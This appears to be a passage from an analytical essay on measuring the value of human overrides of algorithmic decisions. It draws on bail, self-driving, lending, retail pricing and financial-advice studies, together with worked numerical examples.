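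As in the car-loan experiment, these disagreements are with people who had not seen the algorithm's choice, so they are not strictly overrides. Here the distinction matters a great deal. Leaving out people who withdrew, screeners working blind agreed with the algorithm on 60 percent of the candidates it approved. When screeners in the other half learned of its choice and gave their opinion, they agreed on 85 percent. Disagreement fell from 40 percent to 15, so most of the candidates behind the 37 percent figure would probably not have been overrides at all. Those that remained might have been the screeners' best objections or merely their most stubborn ones. (Elsewhere the draft describes the algorithm's role as hidden from recruiting staff, so it is unclear which screeners learned of it.)

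In principle, a court could do something similar by releasing a random half of the defendants it jailed against the algorithm's advice. In the invented court, that would mean freeing 50 people whom a judge had just found too dangerous to release, 15 of whom would commit misconduct. Few courts would agree to this, and one year of releases might not be enough. With 50 releases, the estimated misconduct rate of 30 percent would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so it would not clearly exceed the break-even rate of 20 percent.

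### Simulating the algorithm's path

Engineers can sometimes calculate what a self-driving car's algorithm would have done next. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) analyzes 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019. The software drove while a trained operator sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over at any moment. Each takeover is an override, and the comparison is with the software driving alone.

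The two policies produce the same driving as long as the operator leaves the software in control, so only the takeovers need a counterfactual. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) gives this as the method's main advantage over pure simulation, because the real software drove the real car nearly all the time.

For each takeover, the engineers started a simulation from the car's recorded position, speed and sensor readings, and let the software continue driving for a few seconds. They then checked whether the simulated car would have occupied the same space as anyone else on the road. If so, they replaced that person's recorded movements with a model of how people brake and swerve.

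This second step matters because other people reacted to what the operator did. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian who turns out not to be crossing. The operator takes over and maintains speed, so the driver behind never brakes. If the simulated car slows while the driver behind follows the recorded path, the simulation shows a crash that any attentive driver would have avoided.

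The cars made contact with something 20 times, including once when a pedestrian walked into a stationary car. One of these contacts happened during another 65,000 miles driven with no operator aboard. In the simulations, 27 more contacts would have happened if the software had kept driving instead of the operator taking over. In two of the actual contacts, the operator had taken over and the simulated impact was somewhat worse than the real one. On this evidence, the operators prevented 27 contacts and made two less severe, none of them likely to cause severe injury. In more than 99.9 percent of takeovers, there was no contact in the simulation, so nearly all overrides made no difference by this measure.

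These results depend on assumptions about software and people. The engineers ran the software version that was in the car at the time, because later versions had learned from these takeovers and would have made the 2019 software look better than it was. The model of other road users gives a single response to each situation, although real people vary. In one simulated crash, a car traveling the wrong way at night hits the stopped Waymo vehicle at 29 miles per hour. The engineers assumed the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve, but an alert driver might have avoided the crash.

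Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation can produce crashes that would not have happened and miss crashes that would have. Even rare misses could matter. If 27 contacts are less than 0.1 percent of takeovers, there were more than 27,000 takeovers. If the simulation missed a contact in one of every thousand, the operators prevented roughly twice as many contacts as it counted.

The miles without an operator provide a direct but weak check. With operators aboard, there were 19 actual and 27 simulated contacts, together about one per 133,000 miles. At that rate, the 65,000 miles without an operator would be expected to produce about half a contact, and there was one. The paper notes that even the full 6.1 million miles are too few to draw conclusions about severe crashes.

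Simulation is credible here because the missing outcome is only seconds away and depends largely on physics. For a jailed defendant, a simulation would have to predict months of the person's life. The risk score is already an attempt to do that, so using it to fill in the missing outcomes would be circular, because it would mean judging each disagreement by the algorithm's own prediction.

### A supervisor who may never find out

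People who override algorithms face the same gaps in the record as researchers. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, study how these gaps affect a decision-maker trying to learn from experience. In their model, a person supervises a machine on a series of high-stakes tasks, such as deciding whether a patient needs a biopsy. The person makes the best choice for each patient and updates a belief about whether the machine is better. But the person learns whether the machine was right only by acting. If a doctor decides against a biopsy, no one checks, and the doctor's belief doesn't change. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

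A simplified example shows how learning can stall. Suppose a doctor thinks the machine is equally likely to be good, meaning that 80 percent of its recommendations to do a biopsy are correct, or poor, meaning that 40 percent are. By Bayes' rule, a biopsy that finds disease doubles the odds that the machine is good (0.8/0.4), and a biopsy that finds nothing divides them by three (0.2/0.6). After two biopsies that find nothing, the odds are 1 to 9, so the doctor gives the machine a 10 percent chance of being good. But even a good machine has a 4 percent chance of starting this badly. If the doctor now does a biopsy only when the machine's advice matches their own examination, they will learn how often the two are right when they agree, but little about which is right when they disagree.

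In the full model, the failure can be permanent. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* identifies conditions under which the decision-maker hesitates forever, regularly overruling the machine but never ignoring it completely. The decision-maker can also wrongly come to believe that the machine is better. De Véricourt and Gurkan compare these results with two benchmarks, one in which the person and the machine don't interact and one in which the person can't overrule the machine.

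ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work, says in its announcement that people often blame persistent overruling on a mistrust of machines. In the model, it can also come from a work setting that prevents people from learning. This theoretical result doesn't show how common the problem is, but it is a good reason not to treat experienced supervisors' opinions, or a fall in their override rate, as evidence of whether they or the algorithm decide better.

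A bail judge can find out how a defendant would behave on release only by releasing them. Over a year, the judges in the invented court could learn that 105 of their 150 lenient overrides, or 70 percent, turned out well, but they would never learn that only 30 of their 100 harsh overrides were justified. They were right in 135 of all 250 overrides, or 54 percent, so even judges who counted every outcome they could see would overrate their overrides.

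## The value of particular overrides

In the invented court, the judges' 250 overrides corrected 135 of the algorithm's errors and added 115 new ones. The net gain of 20 combines a gain from lenient overrides with a loss from harsh ones.

| Overrides | Number | Right | Wrong | Share right | Net errors avoided (ℓ = 1) | Per override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 150 | 105 | 45 | 70% | 60 | 0.40 |
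| Harsh | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30% | −40 | −0.40 |
| All | 250 | 135 | 115 | 54% | 20 | 0.08 |

### Matching the value to the decision

A court deciding whether to make every recommendation binding needs the average over all overrides, because the change would prevent both lenient and harsh ones. A court that could restrict only one kind needs a separate average for each. If judges could overrule a recommendation to detain but not one to release, lenient overrides would still avoid 60 errors, harsh overrides would no longer add 40, and the court would make 255 − 60 = 195 errors. Even the best cut-off on the score leads to 213 errors, so the judges must know something useful about the people they release against advice.

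The figure of 195 assumes that judges would make the same 150 lenient overrides under the new rule, but a judge who could no longer jail some defendants might become stricter with others. A real court also couldn't calculate the −40, because it never sees how jailed defendants would have behaved. With those cautions, the same calculation works for any set of overrides a court can pick out in advance, such as those by one judge or for one type of charge.

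Most reforms are smaller than a ban. Suppose the court starts to require a supervisor's signature for each lenient override, and judges respond by making 130 instead of 150. Of the 20 defendants who now go to jail, 12 would have committed misconduct and 8 would not. The lost overrides were worth 8 − 12 = −4, or −0.2 each, so the requirement helps slightly. An administrator who looked only at the average value of a lenient override, which is +0.4, would have rejected it.

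These 20 are the *marginal* overrides, the ones that a small change in the rules would add or remove. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) connects its model of recommendations to a related idea in economics, the marginal treatment effect, which is the effect of a decision in cases where the person making it is almost undecided. Requiring a signature might deter judges who are almost undecided, but also busy judges with good reasons to override. Two rules that each remove 20 overrides can therefore have different effects.

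Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers with high override rates ended up with worse hires. This suggests that the additional overrides did harm, though managers who override often may simply be worse at choosing people.

A court can value marginal overrides without knowing which ones they are. If it required the signature in a random half of cases, it might find 20 fewer releases per 1,000 defendants and 12 fewer releases ending in misconduct. The misconduct rate among the marginal cases would then be 12/20, or 60 percent. The method also works for harsh overrides, because the court can observe how defendants behave when judges no longer jail them.

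### Hit rates

The judges' overrides corrected 135 of the algorithm's errors and introduced 115 new ones, for a net gain of 20. An administrator could truthfully report the 135 corrections alone, but that would leave out the new errors. The *hit rate*, the share of overrides that turn out right, accounts for both and is 0.54 here. With ℓ = 1, the net gain per override is twice the hit rate minus one, or 2 × 0.54 − 1 = 0.08.

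A hit rate does not measure how many overrides judges made. Judges who made only 10 overrides and got 9 right would have a hit rate of 90 percent and a net gain of 8, which is less than the 20 that the judges achieve with a hit rate of 54 percent. A court that rewarded high hit rates would encourage judges to overrule only the most obvious mistakes.

The hit rate is more misleading when the two kinds of error are not equally bad. Suppose a release that ends in misconduct is three times as bad as a needless detention, so ℓ = 1/3. The lenient overrides, 70 percent of which were right, prevent 105 needless detentions, worth 35, but lead to 45 releases ending in misconduct, for a net loss of 10. The harsh overrides, only 30 percent of which were right, prevent 30 such releases and cause 70 needless detentions, which count for 23.3, for a net gain of 6.7. Overall, the judges' overrides now produce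 a net loss of 3.3, although their hit rate is still 54 percent.

The threshold for release is a risk of ℓ/(1 + ℓ), or 25 percent when ℓ = 1/3. At that threshold, a lenient override is worthwhile only if it has more than a 75 percent chance of being right, while a harsh one needs only more than a 25 percent chance.

### Overrides by loan officers

In lending, the size of a mistake also varies from case to case. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI system decided every application. A cap on interest rates limited how much the company could charge risky borrowers, and the system began rejecting more applications than the company wanted, so the company hired loan officers to make the final decisions. An officer sees the AI's recommendation, including an amount, interest rate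 and term, and then meets the applicant online for about half an hour.

For each of 18,490 loans that officers approved in 2024, the researchers subtracted the estimated profit on the AI's terms from the profit on the officer's terms, then divided by the amount borrowed. The officers did better than the AI on 52 percent of the loans, and the median difference was 0.02 percent, but the mean was about −0.5 percent. After the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent at each end, the differences ran from −27 to +11 percent.

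The AI had recommended denial for 61 percent of the approved loans. The share of all denial recommendations that officers overruled cannot be calculated from this sample, because it leaves out every application that an officer refused. The two shares can differ. In the invented court, 20 percent of the people released (150 of 750) were released against advice, but the judges overruled half of all recommendations to detain.

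It also leaves out overrides in which an officer turns down someone the AI would have accepted. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of those refused loans may have been profitable. The average of −0.5 percent therefore combines loans the AI would have rejected but the officer approved with loans that both approved, often on different terms.

Even for overrides in that direction, the researchers credit the AI with the profit the loan would have made at the amount and rate it suggested, which the system provides even when it recommends denial. Following the recommendation to deny would have earned nothing from that borrower.

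In one example from the paper, an officer offered a borrower up to 200,000 yuan at 13.8 percent, where the AI had suggested up to 100,000 at 15.8 percent. The borrower took 100,000 and repaid it, and the company made 5,933 yuan. The researchers assume that under the AI's lower limit the borrower would have taken half as much and repaid it on the same schedule, for a profit of 3,491 yuan. They therefore credit the officer with a gain of 2,442 yuan, or 2.4 percent of the amount borrowed. The method would give the same result if the AI had recommended denying the loan, although the officer's gain over an actual denial would be 5.9 percent. If the AI had recommended denial and the borrower had defaulted, costing the company 40,000 yuan, the method would still assign the AI a loss of about 20,000 yuan.

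The method thus tends to understate both the gains and the losses from lending against the AI's advice. It measures whether officers set better terms more than whether they were right to lend. The company hired them mainly because the AI was refusing too many people, so the −0.5 percent is a poor measure of whether hiring them was worthwhile.

Chen and colleagues also tried assuming that the company would have lent the money to other borrowers. For loans the AI wanted to deny, they replaced its suggested rate with the average rate on the previous month's loans. Their conclusions about when officers do better or worse held up. But the calculation still credits the AI with a loan of the size it suggested, and a full answer would need the profit on the loans the company would have made instead.

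Relative to the AI's terms, officers did 0.9 percentage points better when their comments mentioned support from the borrower's family, 1.1 points worse when the officer and borrower came from the same province, and 1.4 points worse when the borrower had unpaid loans elsewhere. The company could use these patterns to decide which overrides need a second opinion. But the patterns are correlations, and loan size may explain some of them. If officers lend more to people whose families will help, the method automatically credits the officers with a larger profit whenever those people repay.

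### Did the recommendation cause the disagreement?

A judge who jails someone against an algorithm's recommendation might have jailed the same person without seeing it, or might have been reacting to it. Wang and Baiocchi sort decisions into four *concordance classes*, according to whether the decision would match the recommendation if the decision-maker saw it, and whether it would match if they didn't.

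| Class | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown | What the file records if shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always aligned | agree | agree | agreement |
| Yielding | disagree | agree | agreement |
| Never aligned | disagree | disagree | override |
| Contrarian | agree | disagree | override |

The classes resemble four types of response that McLaughlin and Spiess described earlier, in a model where the algorithm can also make no recommendation. In that model, people may ignore a recommendation, comply with it or defy it. They may also "change", which means making one decision without a recommendation and the opposite decision with any recommendation.

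If the alternative is the algorithm deciding alone, an override has the same value whether it is never aligned or contrarian. If the alternative is judges working without the recommendation, a never-aligned override has no value, because the judge would have made the same decision anyway. The 26 errors that the invented court avoids by showing judges the recommendation all come from yielding and contrarian cases, and the yielding cases aren't overrides.

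Nobody can tell a case's class from one decision, because the court observes either D(1) or D(0) but not both. An override could be never aligned or contrarian. A randomized experiment gives some information about how many are contrarian. The judges disagree with 250 recommendations per 1,000 when they see them and 210 when they don't, so contrarian cases outnumber yielding ones by 40. On these counts alone, anywhere from 40 to all 250 of the overrides could be contrarian. Data on outcomes raise the minimum slightly. When the recommendation is hidden, the judges release 52 people whom the algorithm would detain and who then commit misconduct. When the judges see it, they release 45 such people, so at least 7 cases must be yielding and at least 47 contrarian.

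Wang and Baiocchi assume that no decisions are contrarian. McLaughlin and Spiess similarly rule out defying and changing, which they say usually make sense only if the algorithm is badly designed or incentives are perverse. On this assumption, every override is a decision the person would also have made without the algorithm, and the average effect in yielding cases is easy to calculate. Suppose that in another court, showing the recommendation raises agreement from 75 to 80 percent and avoids 10 errors per 1,000 cases. Then 50 cases per 1,000 are yielding, and showing the recommendation avoids an average of 10/50 = 0.2 errors in each.

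In the invented court, agreement falls when judges see the recommendation, so the assumption must be false. The formula would give 26/(−40) = −0.65, which suggests that yielding does harm, when it may well do good. A rise in agreement wouldn't prove the assumption either, since 100 yielding cases and 50 contrarian ones would produce the same rise as 50 yielding cases and no contrarian ones. Contrarian decisions can also be reasonable. A judge who was about to release a defendant with an alarming police report might see that the algorithm recommends release, check whether it used the report, and then jail the defendant.

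The class of a case can also change as people get used to an algorithm. Wang and Baiocchi therefore define one set of classes for someone seeing a recommendation for the first time and another for someone who has always had them. Suppose yielding cases rise with experience from 5 to 10 percent of the total, and each still avoids 0.2 errors. Habituation then prevents another 10 errors per 1,000 cases. It would also prevent another 10 if the share stayed at 5 percent but the gain per yielding case doubled to 0.4 because people had learned when to defer.

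### Using the intended decision

A court could observe both decisions by asking the judge for a provisional one before showing the recommendation, although a judge who has committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. The provisional decision is also useful in itself, because it may reflect information the algorithm doesn't have. *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet, 2024) shows how a rule can use it. In the paper's main example, a doctor says whether they would send a patient to intensive care, and a rule then combines that answer with the patient's recorded characteristics.

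A bail version has three groups of 100 defendants, each with a different range of scores. With ℓ = 1, a rule based only on the score would release everyone, because fewer than half of each group would commit misconduct.

| Group | Misconduct among those the judge would release | Misconduct among those the judge would jail | Errors, releasing everyone | Errors, following the judge | Errors, best rule using both |
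|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 60 | 28 of 40 | 40 | 24 | 24 (follow the judge) |
| 2 | 13 of 70 | 7 of 30 | 20 | 36 | 20 (release everyone) |
| 3 | 30 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 45 | 65 | 35 (do the opposite) |
| All | | | 105 | 125 | 79 |

The judge makes more errors overall than the score-based rule, yet using the judge's intended decisions helps cut the total from 105 to 79. Stensrud and colleagues prove that the best rule that uses the intended decision never does worse than the best rule without it, or than people acting on their intentions. This is because a rule that uses the intended decision as an input can be set to ignore it or always follow it.

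Stensrud and colleagues give a historical example in which the best decision was sometimes the opposite of what an expert intended. In the 19th century, doctors sent women to elite teaching hospitals when they expected complications, but the physician Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that these women were dying more often of childbed fever. Doctors at those hospitals were coming straight from autopsies without washing their hands, so some of these women would have been better off not being sent there.

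Finding the best rule requires knowing the misconduct rate among people the judge would jail, which ordinary files don't contain. Stensrud and colleagues calculate it by subtraction. In group 1, the files show that 12 of the 60 people released committed misconduct. Suppose an experiment released a random sample of the group and found a misconduct rate of 40 percent. Then 40 of the full 100 would commit misconduct if released. Since 12 of them are among those the judge released, the other 28 must be among those the judge jailed. Such randomization is much easier in medicine, where a trial can provide the overall rate and hospital records can show doctors' usual decisions.

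Stensrud and colleagues had no trial for their intensive-care example, so they relied on the fact that doctors admit fewer patients when beds are scarce. Of 13,011 patients at British hospitals, 86 percent survived for seven days. They estimated that 93 percent would have survived under a rule based on age, sex and a measure of organ failure, and 97 percent under a rule that also used the doctor's decision. But the 95 percent confidence intervals are 40 to 100 percent for the first rule and 77 to 100 percent for the second, so these data don't show that either rule would improve on the doctors' decisions.

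How much a person's intention adds probably depends on the person. Angelova and colleagues built an algorithm to predict bail judges' decisions from information that the original tool also had. The stronger group of judges did better than the algorithm's imitation of them, which suggests that their additional information was useful. The weaker group did worse than its imitation, so a rule that gave every judge's intention the same weight would mix useful information with noise.

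The guarantee also assumes that people keep forming intentions as they did in the data. A judge who learns that the court does the opposite of what judges intend in group 3 might start stating the opposite of their real intention. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2026) describes a further problem when decisions recur, as in treating back pain over several months. People whose intentions have no effect have little reason to think them through, especially if an algorithm has repeatedly overruled them. Laurendeau and colleagues propose letting people decide until switching to the algorithm should improve results, after which the algorithm decides and nobody has to state an intention. In theory, the best rule of this type does at least as well as having either people or the algorithm decide throughout.

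McLaughlin and Spiess leave the final decision with people and change the recommendations. In their online experiment, each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from one of several algorithms, assigned at random. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. Participants given it did better than both people without help and the best algorithm alone.

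They also point out that how people respond to a recommendation depends on the algorithm's whole pattern of recommendations. A manager has little reason to heed advice to hire someone if the algorithm recommends hiring everyone. Overrides may therefore become more or less valuable when the algorithm is replaced, even if the same people make them in similar cases.

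## The value of having the option to override

The invented court's 250 overrides avoid 20 errors, but judges must review all 1,000 cases to make them. Suppose each review takes $150 worth of a judge's time, and the court would pay $5,000 to avoid one error. The reviews then cost $150,000, while the avoided errors are worth $100,000. Giving judges the option to override therefore leaves the court $50,000 worse off, the equivalent of 10 errors.

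The value of this standing power, the *override option*, therefore has to include costs as well as errors:

option value = (loss + costs without the power) − (loss + costs with the power).

In the court, this is (255 + 0) − (235 + 30) = −10. The option would break even if the burden of each review were equivalent to 0.02 errors. The court could also keep the power but have judges review only the 300 recommendations to detain. They could still make all their lenient overrides, which avoid 60 errors, and the total burden of review would be equivalent to only 9 errors.

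The option to override is worth the same as all the overrides combined if removing it would change only the overridden decisions. For that to be true, reviews must cost nothing, the same algorithm must keep making decisions from equally good information, and the people affected must respond to a decision the same way whether or not a human could have changed it.

Removing judges' power to override could easily affect the quality of the information the algorithm receives. Court staff might answer its questions less carefully if they knew that no judge would read the file. If the algorithm alone then made 270 errors instead of 255, the option to override would avoid 35 errors before costs. Staff might instead take more care because no judge would catch their mistakes. If the algorithm alone then made 240 errors, the option would avoid only 5. An estimate based on the court's files would be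 20 errors avoided in both cases, because the files come from a system in which judges have the power. Learning what happens without it requires taking it away, or granting it to some people and not to others.

### Blocking overrides at two retailers

Zalando, a large European online fashion shop, uses an algorithm to set a discount of between 0 and 70 percent for each product in each country. Category managers, who each look after one part of the range, can propose replacing this with a deeper discount, always the same one for every country. Other managers approve the proposals in large batches without considering individual products.

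*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on managers' power to override an algorithm's prices. In the control groups, managers could propose discounts as usual, and these took effect once approved. In the treatment groups, managers could still propose discounts, but the company blocked these discounts and kept the algorithm's price.

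The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the risk, the company included only the half of the managers' discounts that its software ranked as likely to do worst, based on the difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's. The second experiment lasted 13 days, covered about 650,000 products in eight countries, and blocked every discount in the treatment group. The table gives the effects of blocking, with 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

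| Experiment and products | Change in revenue | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|
| First: discounts expected to do worst | −60.3% (−64 to −57) | +236.5% (+178 to +295) |
| Second: whole range | −3.7% (−8 to +1) | −3.6% (−9 to +2) |
| Second: only products with a manager's discount | −38.1% (−46 to −30) | −12.7% (−29 to +4) |
| of these, the half expected to do worse | −20.9% (−28 to −14) | +10.5% (−9 to +30) |
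| of these, the half expected to do better | −51.2% (−62 to −41) | −32.1% (−54 to −11) |

Blocking the discounts expected to do worst clearly raised profit, but the 237 percent figure doesn't necessarily mean that profit more than tripled. Huelden and colleagues divide the change by the absolute size of the profit or loss that the products would otherwise have made, and one half of this sample would have made a loss.

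They summarize the second experiment as showing that blocking all interventions reduces revenue and has no significant effect on profit. The fall in revenue is clear only among the products for which managers had an approved discount, about 7 percent of the total. Across all products, the change in revenue is not distinguishable from zero.

The value of the option to override is best measured across the whole product range. Blocking discounts raised prices by about 14 percent on the products concerned, yet the average price across the range fell by 0.3 percent. Huelden and colleagues believe the algorithm lowered other prices to balance the overall level. If so, removing the managers' power changed prices that no manager had touched, and adding up the value of each override would miss those changes.

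The estimate for the whole product range is too imprecise to show how much those other prices mattered. Products with managers' discounts bring in about 7 percent of Zalando's profit, so losing 12.7 percent of the profit on them would reduce total profit by about 0.9 percent. The whole-range estimate is a loss of 3.6 percent, but its interval easily includes a loss of 0.9 percent.

The average also combines useful and harmful discounts. Blocking the half of the discounts expected to do better reduced profit on those products by about a third, which is good evidence that managers know something the algorithm doesn't. Huelden and colleagues recommend keeping managers' power to override the algorithm but blocking proposals with poor expected margins. The evidence for blocking comes mostly from the first experiment, because in the second the gain from blocking the worse half could be zero. Managers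 might also propose different discounts once they knew that a rule would reject some.

Two weeks may be too short to judge a discount. Managers sometimes cut a price because a product is overstocked, and the cost of leaving it unsold may come months later. The results also depend on the managers' narrow power. They could only lower prices, and they did so uniformly across countries. In the treatment groups, prices varied more from country to country, which suggests that uniform discounts were part of the problem. Managers who could easily set a discount for each country might do better.

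An earlier experiment at a car parts retailer had a clearer average result. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, studied a tool that recommended removing products from particular stores, though the merchants responsible for those products could decide to keep them. For each of 4,397 products, the company followed the tool's recommendation in a random 15 percent of those stores and the merchant's decision in the other 85 percent. The 85 percent were the control group, since merchants could normally override the tool.

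Merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent. But they increased profit on products in the growth stage, when sales are still rising, and reduced it on mature and declining products. This makes sense if the tool relies on past sales, which are less informative about a product that is still gaining popularity. The retailer could therefore let merchants overrule the tool on growing products and require them to follow it on the rest.

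In both companies, staff kept doing their usual work while the company ignored some of their decisions. The experiments therefore measure how the overrides affected sales and profits, but not how much staff time the company would save by ending them. At the car-parts retailer, that saving would strengthen the case against overrides on mature and declining products. At Zalando, where the effect on total profit could be slightly positive or negative, the saving in managers' time could determine whether overrides are worth keeping. The experiments also don't show how staff would behave after permanently losing the power to override. Managers who could no longer change prices might stop following fashion trends so closely, and the company might then lack that knowledge for other decisions.

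### Giving lenders more discretion

In the lending experiment by Costello and colleagues, the lenders knew that their power had changed. The 428 lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay later. They used a service called Credit2B, which scored each customer from 0 to 100 and recommended how much credit to allow.

Lenders in the control group couldn't change the recommended amount in the system, but not all of them had to follow it. Some employers insisted on the recommendation, while others let lenders depart from it within limits or with a senior manager's approval. Treated lenders could use a slider to change the recommended amount itself. The new amount then appeared in the credit report that many of them needed to approve a loan.

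The experiment therefore can't show how a binding algorithm would have performed. Across the sample, the amount lent differed from the recommendation by 62 percent on average. After the slider was introduced in late 2018, the treated lenders' departures from the recommendation grew by 18 percent more than the control group's. The treated lenders moved credit from some customers to others without lending more in total.

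Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13 percent more among the treated lenders' customers than among the control group's. The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model presumably had little information. The treated lenders did worse on late payment with customers that many lenders were competing for. The treated lenders may have accepted more risk to win business, since their orders rose by 68 percent more than the control group's. That is a very large effect for two months, and the order figures come largely from customers' own projections. Still, counting only late payments would undervalue discretion if lenders were accepting some late payments to gain sales.

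The system did not save the slider adjustments, so nobody could have valued each override separately. Costello and colleagues instead compared all the lenders who received the slider, whether or not they used it, with all those who did not receive it. Medical researchers call this an *intention-to-treat* comparison. It works well for valuing an option because it includes every effect of giving people that option.

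One such change could be that lenders who had just been invited to use their own knowledge started watching their customers more closely, which could reduce late payment even if they never moved the slider. Costello and colleagues could not observe this, but they emailed a group of treated lenders, and the seven replies gave no sign of changes in staffing or incentives. Extra monitoring would distort a researcher's estimate of whether lenders' judgment beats the model's, but a company deciding whether to offer the slider would want to count both the benefit of that monitoring and the staff time it takes.

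The treated lenders also received an email and a webinar invitation encouraging them to use their private information. The results therefore measure the combined effect of the slider and this encouragement, and a company that added a slider without telling anybody might see less change.

### The same advice, with and without a banker

A human's final say can also affect people who only receive the decision. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied this at a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. They trained a model to predict which borrowers would default, and it was right about 73 percent of the time on loans not used in training.

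In the first stage, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, once before and once after seeing the AI's estimate of the risk. The bankers had the final say on each recommendation and earned money for being right. Their final recommendations matched the AI's in 70 percent of cases. Overall, the bankers' recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

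In the second stage, customers visiting two branches considered ten of these loans and decided whether to invest €100 in each, before and after receiving advice. The researchers randomly gave some customers the AI's advice and others the advice that bankers had most often given after seeing the AI's estimate. Each customer knew the source. The two sets of advice differed on two of the ten loans, and each set was right about seven. The bankers had therefore corrected one of the AI's recommendations and made a correct one wrong, so by a simple count their overrides had no net value.

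Yet customers' final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when it came from a banker working with AI than when no banker was involved (95 percent confidence interval 6.5 to 24.5). On four loans, the two sources gave identical recommendations and risk ratings, and customers still followed them 79 percent of the time with a banker and 68 percent without, so the difference was not because the bankers' advice was easier to accept.

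An effect on trust like this breaks the disagreement-case formula, because the choice of policy no longer affects outcomes only through the decision. To allow for it, the loss from a decision has to depend on who had the final say. Let C_a(d) be the loss from decision d when the algorithm has the final say, and C_h(d) the loss from the same decision when a person has it. The difference between the two policies is then the average, over all cases, of

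[C_a(A) − C_a(D(1))] + [C_a(D(1)) − C_h(D(1))].

The first bracket is zero whenever the person follows the recommendation, as in the original formula. The second bracket compares the same decision under the two arrangements, and it can differ from zero in every case. A researcher who looked only at overrides would miss the second bracket.

Extra trust helps only if the advice is good enough. Suppose customers follow a banker's advice 11 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. If the advice is right 70 percent of the time, customers would make 7.7 more good decisions and 3.3 more bad ones per 100, a net gain of 4.4. If it is right only 40 percent of the time, there would be a net loss of 2.2. Yang and colleagues give a similar warning about unreliable AI.

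In their experiment, customers gained from the extra trust. Final payoffs rose by an estimated 45 percent, but this may exaggerate the typical gain because the logarithmic calculation behind it gives great weight to payoffs near zero. The sample was also small, with 87 customers across the two groups. A later online experiment gave everyone identical advice on all ten loans and stated the same accuracy for both sources. Participants followed the advice in 71 percent of decisions when a banker was involved and 65 percent when one was not. That raw difference is in the same direction, though it isn't quite statistically significant.

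A third group of customers received the bankers' advice without knowing that AI was involved, and followed it about as often as those who knew. Customers therefore seem to have responded to the banker's presence rather than to a belief that a banker and an AI make a particularly good team. Yang and colleagues' online results suggest that emotional trust explains much of the effect.

If that is right, a bank could get the same benefit from a banker who approved every recommendation without reading it. The option to override would then have value even though the banker never used it, but customers would be trusting a check that didn't take place.

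### When people would refuse the algorithm

All these comparisons assume that an algorithm would stay in use if people could not change its decisions, but they might abandon it instead. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this with forecasts of how high-school students ranked on a standardized math test. In their first study, 288 people each made 20 forecasts and earned up to $5 for accuracy. They could choose to use a statistical model, which they knew missed by an average of 17.5 percentiles.

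| What people could do if they chose the model | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Nothing: its forecasts were final | 32% |
| Change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Replace 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |

Participants who refused the model made their own forecasts without seeing its numbers, which is the human-alone policy. Participants who couldn't change the model's forecasts made larger errors on average than those who could. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the larger errors to these participants using the model less often, since they were no worse at forecasting.

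A second study, with 816 people online, found that even a little control made people more willing to use the model. When the model's forecasts were final, 47 percent of people chose it. When people could change each forecast by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, the shares were 71, 71 and 68 percent. Those with the 2-percentile limit changed the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average, while the model's typical error was 17.5. The changes themselves therefore had almost no effect on accuracy, but the option to make them still reduced people's errors because more people used the model.

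The effect may also last beyond the first decision. In a third study, people who had been free to modify the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose the model again.

Suppose the invented court would reject a binding algorithm and go back to unaided judges, who make 261 errors. The option to override is then worth 261 − 235 = 26 errors instead of 20. The cost of reviews also no longer counts, because judges would read all 1,000 files with or without the algorithm. If reviews cost the equivalent of 30 errors, the option is worth −10 when the court would otherwise use the algorithm alone, and +26 when it would otherwise use no algorithm.

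The option can be worth having even if the overrides do harm. If judges who see the recommendation made 258 errors, as in an earlier example, their overrides would be worth −3, but the option would be worth +3 to a court that would otherwise have unaided judges. When nobody knows whether the court would accept a binding algorithm, one can weight the two alternatives. If q is the probability that it would, and reviews cost nothing, the expected value of the option is

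q × (−3) + (1 − q) × 3 = 3 − 6q.

The option to override is worth having if the court is more likely to refuse a binding algorithm than to accept it. If reviews are expensive, the probability of refusal has to be even higher, because the court would save the cost of reviews only if it accepted the binding algorithm.

This argument works only if the algorithm is better than what people would otherwise use. In an online experiment reported in *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 people chose between recommendations from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. Participants chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time when they had to delegate the decision completely. Being able to monitor and adjust the recommendation raised this by 7 percentage points, far less than in the forecasting studies. It also made the final decisions less accurate, partly because people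 were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were at their worst. Since the algorithm was no more accurate than the person, getting more people to use it could not make up for the loss.

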